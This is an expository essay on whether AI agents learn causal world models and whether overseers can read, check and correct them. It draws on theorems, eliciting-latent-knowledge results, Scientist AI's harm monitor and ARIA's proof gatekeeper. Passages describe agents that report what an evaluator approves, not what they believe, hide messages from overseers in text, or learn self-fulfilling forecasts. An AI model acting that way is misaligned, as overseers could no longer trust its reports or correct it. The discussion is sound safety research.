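*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the condition that excluded the discount decision. It proves that agents that adapt to interventions must have learned the causal model even when their decisions affect the environment. It also identifies conditions under which one such agent is enough to recover the whole model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

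An earlier short version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes an algorithm for perfect agents. Somebody has to supply the payoff function, the variables that the decision responds to, the variables it directly affects, and the other direct causes of those affected variables. The algorithm then recovers the remaining arrows and mechanisms, except the mechanisms of the variables that the decision directly affects. For an agent that decides on discounts, sales are such a variable, so the output would not show how much a discount changes sales.

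The shop's discount agent can refuse every time, because a discount loses money in both seasons and no local intervention on season or sales, or mixture of such interventions, makes it profitable. The agent would behave the same way whether the true effect were five points or zero. Ceriscioli and Mohan exclude such cases by assuming that no single policy is best under every intervention, so the theorem does not cover ordinary business decisions like this one, where the right answer never changes.

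### Average performance and hidden states

The theorems above require good performance on every task in a large set, which few real agents would achieve. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret over a specified set of tasks, and allows agents that choose partly at random. When the agent can observe the whole state, its choices still approximately determine the transition probabilities.

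When part of the state is hidden, simple bets reveal less about an agent's beliefs. An agent that correctly bets on high sales might think their probability is 55% or 95%. Nayebi therefore compares the event with lotteries of known odds. A tester could ask the agent whether it would rather win if sales are high after an imposed discount or enter a lottery with a 50% chance of winning, then repeat the question with a 60% chance, and so on. If the true probability of high sales is 55%, an agent that knows the shop should choose the lottery once its chance of winning exceeds 55%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 5 percentage points.

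Nayebi also proves that an agent needs memory whenever two histories end in the same observation but require opposite confident bets. If it cannot tell the histories apart, it must lose on at least one of them. How much an agent has to know therefore depends on its tasks, and theorems of this kind cannot show that it tracks a difference that is irrelevant to all of them.

Counterfactuals still cannot be inferred from the agent's choices, because they require a structural causal model and the choices reveal only the probabilities of each action's outcomes.

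### Recoverable is not the same as explicit

The theorems establish that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model, but not that the agent stores a graph. A long table listing the right staffing choice for every possible mixture of interventions would satisfy the first theorem, and the tester could extract the same probabilities from it. Yet nobody could find the arrow from discount to sales in that table, or change it without rewriting many entries. Richens and colleagues similarly note that their result shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

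Extraction also requires many questions. The general procedure finds the probability of each variable while holding all the others fixed, and repeats this for every combination of their values. With four yes-or-no variables this takes up to 32 flip points, and with 20 it takes more than ten million, each of which requires several questions. Prior knowledge of the graph would reduce the number considerably. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) still lists finding the conditions under which such methods can be applied as proposed work.

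The tester also has to name the variables in advance and know what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose the staffing agent has come to dislike paying wages and calls in an assistant only when the probability of high sales exceeds 0.6. Its choice in the first test would then flip at q = 0.571. A tester who assumed a threshold of one half would calculate a probability of 0.125 instead of 0.3, and would mistake the agent's dislike of paying wages for ignorance about discounts.

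Some direct evidence about what networks store comes from a network, cited by Richens and Everitt, that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found the position of the pieces represented inside it. When they altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training data. But a representation of the current board is only part of a world model, because it does not include the rules by which one position leads to another.

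In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found much less. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They did not recover Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas they found made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another, as if the network had learned separate rules of thumb.

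This does not contradict the theorems, because predicting orbits like those in the training data is much easier than choosing well under every intervention. A network could predict such orbits without knowing how a planet would move if somebody doubled the mass of its star. The test also measures what the network learns easily from a little extra training, so it could miss knowledge that is harder to draw out. But it shows that excellent predictions are poor evidence that a network meets the theorems' conditions.

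### Asking the agent

It would be simpler to ask an agent what it knows and train it to answer honestly. The problem of getting such honest answers is called eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means that the people asking cannot observe the answer. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the agent's own causal model, so an honest answer can be false if that model is wrong. They use Richens and Everitt's theorem to prove that the honest answer is the true one when the agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question.

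Rewarding an agent for true answers requires somebody to judge which answers are true. Suppose a shop owner trains an agent to report whether sales were high, and rewards it when the report matches the sales log. One agent might learn to report sales, and another to report what the log will record. Because the log is correct throughout training, they give the same answers. If the log later breaks down and records nothing on a busy day, the first agent infers high sales from the empty shelves, while the second reports low sales.

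The impossibility theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but makes some elsewhere, and that the training method does not favour one agent over another if both perform optimally in training. Friedl and colleagues prove that such a method may produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. Feedback on behaviour therefore cannot rule out this outcome, though the theorem does not establish how likely it is.

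A companion theorem shows that if evaluators make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training reward will copy those mistakes, even when it has the information to avoid them. This theorem is stronger because it concerns what must happen, but it relies on Richens and Everitt's conditions, including that the decision does not affect the environment.

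Both theorems assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make the problem harder. The impossibility no longer holds, however, if the training method favours honest agents over others that perform equally well. Basing the feedback on the network's internal workings as well as its answers might achieve this, and Friedl and colleagues suggest it as future work.

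They consider only questions about the values of variables, not about causal structure, so they have not proved that an agent asked to write down its causal graph may write a misleading one. But the result rests on a more general lemma, which applies whenever two different goals reward the same behaviour in training. "Write the graph that you act on" and "write a graph that the evaluator will approve of" could easily be two such goals. For example, a shop owner who believed that discounts work well might reward a graph with a strong arrow from D to Y, and an agent that never offers a discount might write one.

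## The argument for explicit models, premise by premise

According to the theorems of Richens and Everitt and their successors, an agent that adapts well to change must have learned a good deal about causes. Its owner still has nothing to read. Anyone who wants agents to keep an explicit causal model therefore needs further premises. Assembled from the work of several researchers, the argument runs:

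1. Acting well in changed conditions requires causal knowledge.
2. The people who oversee an agent need to see and correct that knowledge.
3. Nobody can yet reliably read or correct knowledge stored in a network's weights.
4. A readable model can be made accurate enough to be worth using.

So agents should keep a readable causal model.

If the shop's agent overrates discounts because its causal graph lacks the arrow from season to sales, the owner can add the arrow. If the same error is in the weights, the owner can see the agent's discounts but not the error behind them.

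### Who makes the argument

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the broadest version of the argument. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), he defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable record of a set of things in some part of the world. A customer database qualifies, and so does a chess program's record of the board. He complains that nobody can point to where a language model stores its information about a particular person, or to the procedure that updates it.

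Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, propose "mechanistic world models" for scientific discovery, built from reusable mechanisms. In an ordinary structural causal model, each mechanism belongs to one variable in a fixed graph. In theirs, a mechanism specifies only the types of its input and output variables, and a separate "binding" attaches it to particular variables. For example, a model of a chain of shops could use one mechanism for how season and discount affect sales, and bind it to each shop's own season, discount and sales. The system would learn the variables, mechanisms and bindings together, by minimising its prediction errors plus penalties for complexity and for failing to reuse mechanisms, though no existing system does all of this.

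Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, wants a world model without an agent. His *Research Agenda* (2025) describes a process that would take in large amounts of data and produce a model written in something like program code. People would study the model, much as they study a large codebase or a physics textbook, for knowledge that could make advanced AI safe.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also wants to separate knowledge from goals. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing "Scientist AI", whose central part is a neural network called the Predictor. Given a statement in ordinary language, such as "sales will be high on Friday", the Predictor returns the probability that it is true. The training data distinguish facts from claims. If a supplier writes that discounts double sales, the data record that the supplier wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate separately whether the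 claim is true.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) note that such a system has far too many variables for anyone to list its causal equations. They treat a causal model as a program that returns the mechanism for any variable on request. The Predictor only approximates the conclusions that would follow from weighing all such programs against the data. A second component, the Explainer, suggests a few statements relevant to a question, sometimes with a small graph connecting them. People can read these statements but not the whole model, so Scientist AI is only partly explicit.

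*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a programme for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The programme would keep the agent but put a "gatekeeper" in front of it. Experts and AI systems would write a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings in a language that people can understand and computers can use in proofs. The agent could start work only after a proof showed that, in the modelled world, it would stay within agreed limits. One example of a limit is a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the agent harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

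| Proposal | Form of the model | What acts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Databases, maps, board positions and similar records | The system that holds the model | Reliable behaviour |
| Posner and colleagues | Library of mechanisms over learned variables | A system that may also design experiments | Scientific discovery |
| Ruthenis | Program code | The people who read it | Research on AI safety |
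| Bengio and colleagues | Statements in ordinary language, with probabilities | Separate code, or another agent that the Predictor checks | Honest prediction |
| Dalrymple | Mathematical models in a formal language | A neural network, once a proof has cleared it | Safety guarantees |

None of the five relies mainly on a fixed causal graph like the shop's, so support for "explicit models" is not necessarily support for causal graphs.

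### Causal knowledge and the success of scale

The theorems support the claim that agents need causal knowledge, within their assumptions, and some trained networks show what goes wrong without it. Posner and colleagues cite studies of networks trained on gene activity in single cells. One study found that the networks' internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. Another found that such networks were no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing a gene. The shop agent made the same kind of mistake about discounts.

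But a network might acquire causal knowledge without anyone writing it down. Quanta Magazine reported that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form by itself given enough video, simulations and other data. The bet rests on the argument of "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He held that the world is too complicated for people to build its contents into a machine, and that they should build in only general methods for discovering them.

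AI progress since then has favoured this view. Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, published a second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It cites a test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. The testers estimated that the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. It is hard to see how a system could do that without repeatedly and correctly predicting what a piece of code will do.

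Marcus argued in June 2025 that world models had failed to emerge. ChatGPT could explain that a queen may not jump over a knight, then try that move in a game. A newer model, o3, made illegal moves within a few turns. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the examples show what training had not yet achieved by mid-2025 but are weak evidence of its limits.

His better example is Stockfish, a leading chess program that uses a neural network to judge positions and ordinary code to track the board and generate legal moves. So explicit structure and learning can work well together. But chess is an easy case because people can write down all its rules, which they can't do for the behavior of a shop's customers.

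Dalrymple accepts Sutton's point but concludes that people should supply a language for models and leave the content to AI systems working under expert supervision. In the shop, the designers would supply a notation of variables, arrows and probabilities. An AI system would then propose specific arrows, such as one from season to sales, for somebody who knows the trade to check.

Ruthenis similarly distinguishes how a system learns from what it produces. Earlier programs tried to learn by moving from one symbolic structure to a slightly better one. He thinks they failed because such structures are hard to search, and that making the search easier leads more or less to neural networks. A process could use networks throughout and still produce readable code.

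These replies seem to adequately address the historical record, which mostly concerns knowledge that people wrote by hand, but they don't show that a readable model would make an agent more capable. Posner and colleagues concede that scale alone may eventually produce some of the properties they want. If it does, the case for explicit models will depend almost entirely on oversight.

### What overseers need to see

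The usual way to check an AI system is to test it. Dalrymple objects that a test can reveal a fault but that passing proves little, because users will find prompts and uses that the testers did not try. The shop's owner could run the agent through all 1,000 recorded days without learning what it would do if a rival opened next door. Dalrymple prefers a guarantee that covers a range of possible conditions. Such a guarantee requires a model of the agent's surroundings, because harm depends on an action's consequences. For example, whether the command "set D to 1" is safe depends on how discounts affect sales and stock.

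Rules are simpler than explicit causal models, and they are enough when the owner already knows which actions are bad. A cap on discounts, for example, would have saved Anthropic's office shop some money, and nobody needs a causal graph to enforce a cap. But choosing such rules depends on the owner's own causal knowledge. That works well in a small shop, but poorly when the agent knows the business better than the owner does.

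Behaviour also depends on goals, not just knowledge. In his early 2023 essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis argued that people could make an advanced AI safe if they could read and edit its world model, even if its goals and plans stayed hidden. A commenter objected that two agents with the same concepts but different purposes will act differently. An agent with a perfect graph of the shop might still hand out discounts because it wants customers to like it.

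Ruthenis answered that he did not expect an agent to have the right goals just because it had the right concepts. He suggested that developers could find a concept in the readable model, define a goal in terms of it, and train a new agent to pursue that goal. For example, the agent could pursue actual profit instead of whatever the accounts show as profit. Another commenter thought this would work for objects such as chairs but doubted that it would work for human values. Either way, overseers would need more than a readable world model, so the second premise should claim only that such a model is one of the things they need.

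Scientist AI challenges that premise more directly, because its overseers would mostly rely on an automatic check. Before the system releases an answer or allows an action, the Predictor estimates the probability of specified harms with and without that step. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the system compares the two probabilities in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the action if the difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

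Suppose the shop's owner lists stock-outs as a harm. The probability is 37.5% with an imposed discount and 32.5% without one, so the difference is

ln(0.375 / 0.625) − ln(0.325 / 0.675) ≈ 0.22

With a threshold of 0.1 the system blocks the discount, and with a threshold of 0.5 it allows it. The owner chooses the harms and the threshold without looking at any causal arrows. This would be enough for many purposes if the Predictor's probabilities were reliable. But a Predictor that had learned from the records without allowing for the season would compare 45% with 25%, a difference of 0.90 in log-odds, and would block the discount under either threshold. Finding out why would require someone to inspect the causal knowledge.

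### Reading and correcting the weights

Ruthenis expected large networks to store their knowledge in one place, but *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* reports some evidence against this. A technique called ROME edits individual facts in a language model. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but when it wrote about Rome it did not mention the tower. An edit to a fact about cheese did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese. In a causal graph, by contrast, correcting the sales mechanism automatically changes the forecast of stock-outs, because the forecast uses that mechanism.

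Attempts to read networks have had more mixed results. Posner and colleagues describe work with sparse autoencoders, tools that break up a network's internal activity into simpler features. In networks trained on proteins, some of these features matched known biology, such as the sites where other molecules bind. Results from the single-cell networks were disappointing, as described above. Posner and colleagues conclude that these methods interpret the model, not the world. If a network has learned only which genes are active together, even a perfect reading will reveal nothing else.

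This matters a great deal to a scientist who hopes to learn biology from the network, but less to an overseer such as the shop's owner. The owner wants to know what the agent believes, especially if the belief is wrong, so discovering that it attributes 40 points to discounts would be a success.

Explicit models might be unnecessary if better tools could make networks' own world models readable, which Ruthenis thought possible in 2023. He reasoned that many parts of a capable network have to draw on the same knowledge, so the network must store it in a consistent format. Somebody who worked out the format could then decode all of that knowledge at once. He also relied on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world leads different learners to the same high-level concepts.

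Commenters on *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* pointed out that a network may contain several concepts that each roughly match a human one, and that the hypothesis would help only with concepts that the network learns properly and people can understand. By 2025 Ruthenis had turned to producing the model in a readable language from the start, arguing that nobody knows how to decode the one inside a network.

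The premise that weights are unreadable is the most likely to go out of date, since it describes the present state of a young field. But even if people learned to read them, some reasons for an explicit model would remain. Anyone who decoded what the shop's agent knows about discounts would probably write it down as something like a causal graph, but correcting that graph would not change the agent's behaviour, because the graph would only be a copy. The owner would still have to transfer the correction to the weights or, as Ruthenis suggested in 2023, train a new agent to act on the decoded model.

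### Why a readable model might be possible

How accurate a model has to be depends on what it is for. In the shop, a discount has to add more than 20 points to be worth offering, so an estimate of 10 points, give or take 9, is accurate enough to decide against it. Dalrymple aimed for AI systems that beat existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. Ruthenis wants a model that contains scientific knowledge people do not yet have, a much harder task.

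His argument that it can be done is based on compression. People understand complicated things by dividing them into parts simple enough to hold in mind, and he takes their success as evidence that the world can be divided this way. The shortest complete description of a large body of data would use the same structure, because it would include only once whatever several parts have in common. If a hundred shops sell more in the busy season, a description is shorter if it includes the seasonal effect once instead of repeating it for each shop.

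Ruthenis proposes measuring a description's length in a language that people already know, such as Python, so that the result is readable. A neural network is long when written out in Python because every weight adds to the length. A description built from a few reusable definitions would be shorter, so a search for the shortest description should avoid opaque networks.

The argument depends on the world being as orderly as Ruthenis supposes. The shortest description of a thousand customers' tastes, for example, might be a long table of numbers that nobody can interpret. People also know things they cannot put into words, as when they speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Ruthenis admits that some human knowledge may be accessible only through intuition, but thinks a model as clear to people as their own knowledge would be clear enough.

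He also argues that readability would add little overhead. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another, given an interpreter of fixed length, so choosing Python adds at most a constant to a program's length. He applies this result to computation as well, but it covers only length. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a given set of data, and a fixed addition to the length doesn't limit how long the search will take.

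### Concepts that people cannot follow

A model that predicts better than people do may need concepts that people lack. Participants in a discussion under *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* considered an agent that keeps its world model as text and uses a language model to plan with it. One expected the text to drift towards alien wordings and connections. Even text that looked normal might carry hidden messages from the system to itself.

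Ruthenis argues that readers could learn unfamiliar concepts. If the best description needs a new language, the description must first define that language in Python, and the shortest definition would be a series of small steps. A reader could trace a strange term back to familiar ones and then work forwards again, which would be slow but possible, like learning physics from a textbook.

The danger in Scientist AI is that a familiar sentence such as "sales were high" might come to mean something else, such as "the log recorded high sales". Bengio and colleagues expect the training data to prevent this, because each sentence has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. A hidden meaning would need extra complexity to fit them all, and training favours simpler explanations.

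This reply is weakest where the two meanings have always agreed. If a sales log has never been wrong, for example, the penalty for learning the wrong meaning could be small. When a questioner asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio (2025) named this one in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. He said he had arguments against such a drift in meaning but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the system's statements still mean the same thing as they would in an ordinary language model.

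### Too large to inspect

A commenter on *Research Agenda* raised a theorem that the computer scientist Shane Legg proved in 2006. It implies that very powerful predictors must be complex, so no short program can predict everything well. Ruthenis replied that a complex model need not be tangled. Wikipedia is too large for anyone to hold in mind, but people use it easily because they can go straight to the article they want.

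The comparison works for looking things up but is less reassuring about finding causal errors. A reader can check the statements on a page, but the shop agent's error was a missing arrow. That is easy to spot among four variables but very hard among four million, because the reader would first have to think of the right pair.

A more practical form of the objection came up in the discussion of text-based models. A useful model might contain terabytes of connected text, and each plan might produce more material than anyone could sort through. If every step also required running a language model, the process could take too much computation to be feasible.

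Ammann proposes that fleets of AI agents would build and search the large formal models, while people would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. A small, trusted program would check the proofs, which is feasible because a proof can be very hard to find and still easy to check. Ammann also says that ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and verification because AI had advanced faster than the programme expected.

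Suppose the shop's owner specifies that no policy may raise the probability of a stock-out above 40%. With the correct graph, the probability under a daily discount is 37.5%, so the policy passes. If somebody draws the arrow between season and discount the wrong way round, the probability comes out at 45% and the policy fails. Both calculations are valid, and the records fit both graphs, so a proof checker would accept either result. Ammann's approach greatly reduces what people have to read, but they still have to check the assumptions, including the causal arrows, and a large model may have a great many arrows.

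### Nobody has built one at this scale

Program induction tries to make computers write programs that explain data. A commenter who works in the field told Ruthenis that his agenda seemed to require a revolution in it, or even a complete solution to its central problem. Ruthenis replied that a hard goal can become easy with different tools, just as traveling at 120 km/h might have seemed to require a revolution in horse-breeding before the car was invented.

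The commenter was not persuaded. Researchers in program induction already combine their methods with neural networks and have suggested hierarchical representations for decades, so the commenter could not tell what the new tools were. Ruthenis offered to explain in private because he thinks a powerful compression method could also be dangerous, which leaves outsiders with little to assess.

Ruthenis's own account suggests that much work remains. To learn a high-level concept, a system needs many examples of it, but to recognise the examples it seems to need the concept already. For instance, Christmas in a toy shop and July in an ice-cream shop are both busy seasons, but this is obvious only to somebody who already has the idea of a busy season. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to assemble suitable examples automatically, but he thought the whole project might take three to five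 years.

Posner and colleagues discuss a smaller system, PoE-World, in which language models write many small programs that together predict what happens in an environment. The programs are easy to read and can learn from little data, but so far they have worked only on symbolic puzzles and game-like worlds. Posner and colleagues also compare ten existing methods and find none that discovers variables, mechanisms and structure together.

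Better language models may change this. The ability to rebuild a 16,000-line toolkit is evidence for what scale can do, but it also makes written models much easier to produce. Rebuilding software differs from modeling the shop's customers in an important way, because a programmer can run the original software to check the copy. A program that describes the customers can match every past sale and still be wrong about what a discount does.

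### An agent, or only a model

Even if all four premises are true, the readable model does not have to be part of an agent. Ruthenis and Bengio would prefer to have the knowledge without the agent. Bengio compares the ideal to the laws of physics, which allow predictions without any preference about the outcome.

However, a prediction can influence the outcome. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose, then plays badly to make sure it does. In the shop, a forecast of low sales might lead the owner to order little stock, and sales would then be low because there was little to sell. A forecaster rewarded for being right in such cases could learn to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts.

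To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward the Predictor for anything its released predictions cause. It learns from a fixed set of records. Later outcomes may enter a new dataset for a new round of training, but only as ordinary observations. The researchers then prove a bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio illustrates this with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes a hundred moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰.

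Yet programs trained to win at Go do find those moves, so a small R is little reassurance unless C is also limited. The researchers expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm, but they have not measured it in a real system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the result depends on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

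Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that a system without goals could learn enough. In a comment on *Research Agenda*, he pointed out that there is always more to learn about the world. Somebody who cared about wrinkled shirts could learn more about them than any human has ever known, including whether a sheep's diet affects how a shirt made from its wool wrinkles. Byrnes argued that only an agent that wants something has a reason to study one thing rather than another.

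Ruthenis answered that people can do the choosing by deciding what data to put in. They can also combine the model's concepts as needed, just as anyone can imagine a triangular light bulb without having stored the idea. This works for topics that people know they care about, but it is less convincing for causal questions that people cannot answer from records, where somebody has to choose and run an experiment, such as setting discounts by coin toss.

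Byrnes's objection therefore counts against a model with no agent, and if anything supports giving the agent the model. Dalrymple takes a middle course, in which the agent acts and learns while a readable model outside it determines what it may do. The problem is that the two world models can diverge. If a rival opens next door, the agent may soon learn from the day's sales that discounts have become more effective, while the outside model keeps the old figure until somebody changes it.

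## Updatability: changing one part when the world changes

Suppose the shop moves to a new supplier that restocks the shelves faster, and the probability of a stock-out on days of high sales falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The owner can replace that one number in the mechanism for stock-outs and leave the rest of the causal graph alone. The forecast probability of a stock-out then falls from 37.5% to 15.5% if the agent imposes a discount, and from 32.5% to 14.5% if it withholds one. The sales forecasts don't change.

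A world model is updatable if a person or program can change one part of it without changing the others. The part may be a number, a whole mechanism, an arrow or the set of variables. If the agent sets discounts by coin toss instead of following the manager's habits, the arrow from season to discount must be removed. If the shop keeps both suppliers and alternates between them, the graph needs a new variable for the current supplier, with an arrow to stock-outs.

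### Independent mechanisms and sparse change

Changing one number is correct only if the world has changed in just that one respect. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) sets out the assumption behind such edits, the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one mechanism in a system leaves the others as they were, and knowing one does not help in guessing another. The paper derives from this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change in the data usually comes from a change in only a few mechanisms. The idea has roots in economics, where Haavelmo assumed that one equation of a model could change while the others stayed the same.

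They illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations stand at different altitudes in the two countries, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. Someone with a model of the Austrian stations could therefore adapt it to Switzerland by replacing the altitudes and keeping the rule that links altitude to temperature. A model that started with temperatures and predicted altitudes from them would need changes to both parts.

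The same thing happens in the shop. A model could start with the probability of a stock-out and then give the probability of high sales on days with and without one. It would fit the manager's records just as well as the causal version. But after the change of supplier, all three of its numbers would be wrong:

| Reversed model | Old supplier | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a stock-out | 0.35 | 0.15 |
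| Probability of high sales, given a stock-out | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Probability of high sales, given no stock-out | 0.31 | 0.47 |

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) uses the example of a ball on a sloping track to explain why changes tend to follow the causal direction. A child places the ball on the track, and a light barrier measures its speed further down. An older child may choose higher starting positions, which changes the positions but not how speed depends on position. To change the speeds while keeping the same relation from speed back to position, somebody would have to make exactly matching changes to the child's behaviour and the measuring device.

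### When several mechanisms change at once

The hypothesis concerns small changes, and even for those it is only a claim about what usually happens. A rival opening next door could lower sales in both seasons, make customers more responsive to discounts and leave the shop with less bargaining power with its supplier. An agent that revised only the first mechanism would still be wrong about the other two.

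Several mechanisms can also seem to change at once because the graph lacks a variable. Suppose the manager still sets the discounts and the busy season grows from half of all days to 80%. In the shop's full graph, one number changes. In a graph without the season, the share of days with a discount rises from 50% to 68%. The probability of high sales rises from 70% to 77% on discount days and from 30% to 45% on other days. The mechanisms for discounts and sales would both need revision in that graph, although neither the manager nor the customers changed their behaviour.

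*Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) uses this effect to look for hidden influences. If the mechanisms of two variables repeatedly shift together, the method flags the pair as likely to be affected by an unrecorded influence. It assumes that the underlying changes are independent and fairly rare, so it could wrongly infer a hidden influence where the mechanisms themselves tend to change together.

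### Averaging evidence and detecting change

The agent has to infer the new probability, 0.2, from what it observes over the following days, and a standard method of combining evidence can be very slow to do this.

The method represents the agent's knowledge of a probability as a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose average is a / (a + b). In the simplest version, a counts the days with a stock-out and b the days without one. If the agent has seen ten days of high sales under the old supplier, six of them with stock-outs, it starts from Beta(6, 4) and an estimate of 0.60. Ten more such days under the new supplier, two of them with stock-outs, bring it to Beta(8, 12) and an estimate of 0.40. If it had instead seen a hundred days under the old supplier, sixty of them with stock-outs, the same ten new days would move it from Beta(60, 40) to Beta(62, 48), and its estimate would fall only to 0.56.

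More experience with the old supplier therefore makes the agent slower to learn about the new one, and this delay can cost the shop money. Suppose that on days of high sales the agent can pay 30 to keep a courier on standby, which saves the shop 100 if goods run out. This is worthwhile only if the probability of a stock-out is above 0.3, so the agent should stop paying under the new supplier.

| Past days of high sales | Estimate after ten new ones | New ones needed to bring the estimate down to 0.3 |
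|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 300 |
| 500 (the manager's full records) | 0.59 | 1,500 |

The last column assumes that stock-outs occur at exactly the new rate. With the manager's full records, the agent would keep paying for the courier for about eight years.

Adding the counts is a mistake because it treats all the days as evidence about one unchanging probability. The agent must consider whether the probability has changed. It could give every mechanism a small prior probability of having changed, as *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) does in a method for comparing data from different settings.

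Suppose the shop's agent starts with a 5% probability that the stock-out rate has changed, and treats any new rate as equally likely. Two stock-outs in ten days have a probability of 0.011 if the rate is still 0.6, and 0.091 if it has changed to an unknown value. They are therefore about 8.6 times as likely if the rate has changed, which raises the probability of a change from 5% to 31%. After twenty days with four stock-outs in total, that probability reaches 90%. The agent can then mostly disregard the old counts for this mechanism while keeping all its information about seasons, discounts and sales.

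An agent that knows about the new supplier can react sooner. If it starts with a 50% probability of a change, ten days are enough to raise that to 90%. Averaging the old rate and a fresh estimate, weighted by these updated probabilities, gives about 0.29, just low enough for the agent to cancel the courier. A causal graph helps because it shows which mechanism an invoice from a new supplier is likely to concern.

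An agent that discards old records too readily also makes errors. Even with the old supplier, two or fewer stock-outs would occur in about 1.2% of ten-day runs. If the agent watched a thousand such mechanisms and discarded a mechanism's records after every surprise of this size, it would be wrong about twelve times in each ten-day run. Deciding when to reject a mechanism is part of testing a causal graph.

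An agent may also be unsure about the present state of the world. If the sales log arrives late, a week without stock-outs could mean a better supplier or just poor sales. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) represents each possible change as an intervention on a mechanism. The agent keeps a probability for every combination of state and possible change, and revises them all after each observation. The paper proves that the value of a plan still has the mathematical form that existing planning methods rely on. It includes no experiments, and the number of combinations could grow very quickly in a large model.

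### Editing a language model's weights

Researchers have also tried to correct single facts in a language model's weights without disturbing the rest. ROME, an early method, edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how editing one fact in a model affects neighbouring facts. If an athlete changes team, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. The study tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. On average, only 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, and 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same were wrong afterwards.

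The paper's own method plans an edit together with its neighbours and rejects edits that seem too risky. On a newer model with eight billion weights, it correctly answered 72.1% of questions that followed logically from an edit, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier method, but it still got more than a quarter of them wrong. On two measures of how well unrelated facts survived, it scored 72.4 and 63.8 out of 100, against 58.7 and 49.7.

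The researchers also helped every method in that comparison by supplying related facts along with each edit. *SUIT* (2025) reports much lower scores in a test of 100 single edits, where the best of three methods got about 26% of the logical consequences right. None correctly answered any question that reached the edited fact through a different subject. An example of such a question, after an edit to a shop's supplier, is who supplies the shop that a certain person owns. But two of the methods left some kinds of unrelated fact completely intact, so the damage to other knowledge seems to depend a good deal on the method and the test.

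Fine-tuning is another option. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a method that generates many documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the new fact is true, and trains the model on them. Without precautions, the model tended to bring up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

The tests by Huang and colleagues used small models and edited single facts, such as an athlete's team, rather than causal effects. They are good evidence that weights are hard to edit precisely, but not a strong case for causal graphs, since the shop's owner could instead put a note about the supplier in the agent's prompt. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that changes made in the prompt spread to related facts better than changes to the weights. The graph's advantage over a note is that an ordinary program can calculate the consequences, including the 15.5%, without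 relying on the language model to notice them.

The graph can also omit consequences. If the new supplier's goods are of poorer quality, sales may fall, but the shop's graph has no arrow through which the supplier could affect sales, so its sales forecast would wrongly stay the same.

### Arrows that depend on a hidden state

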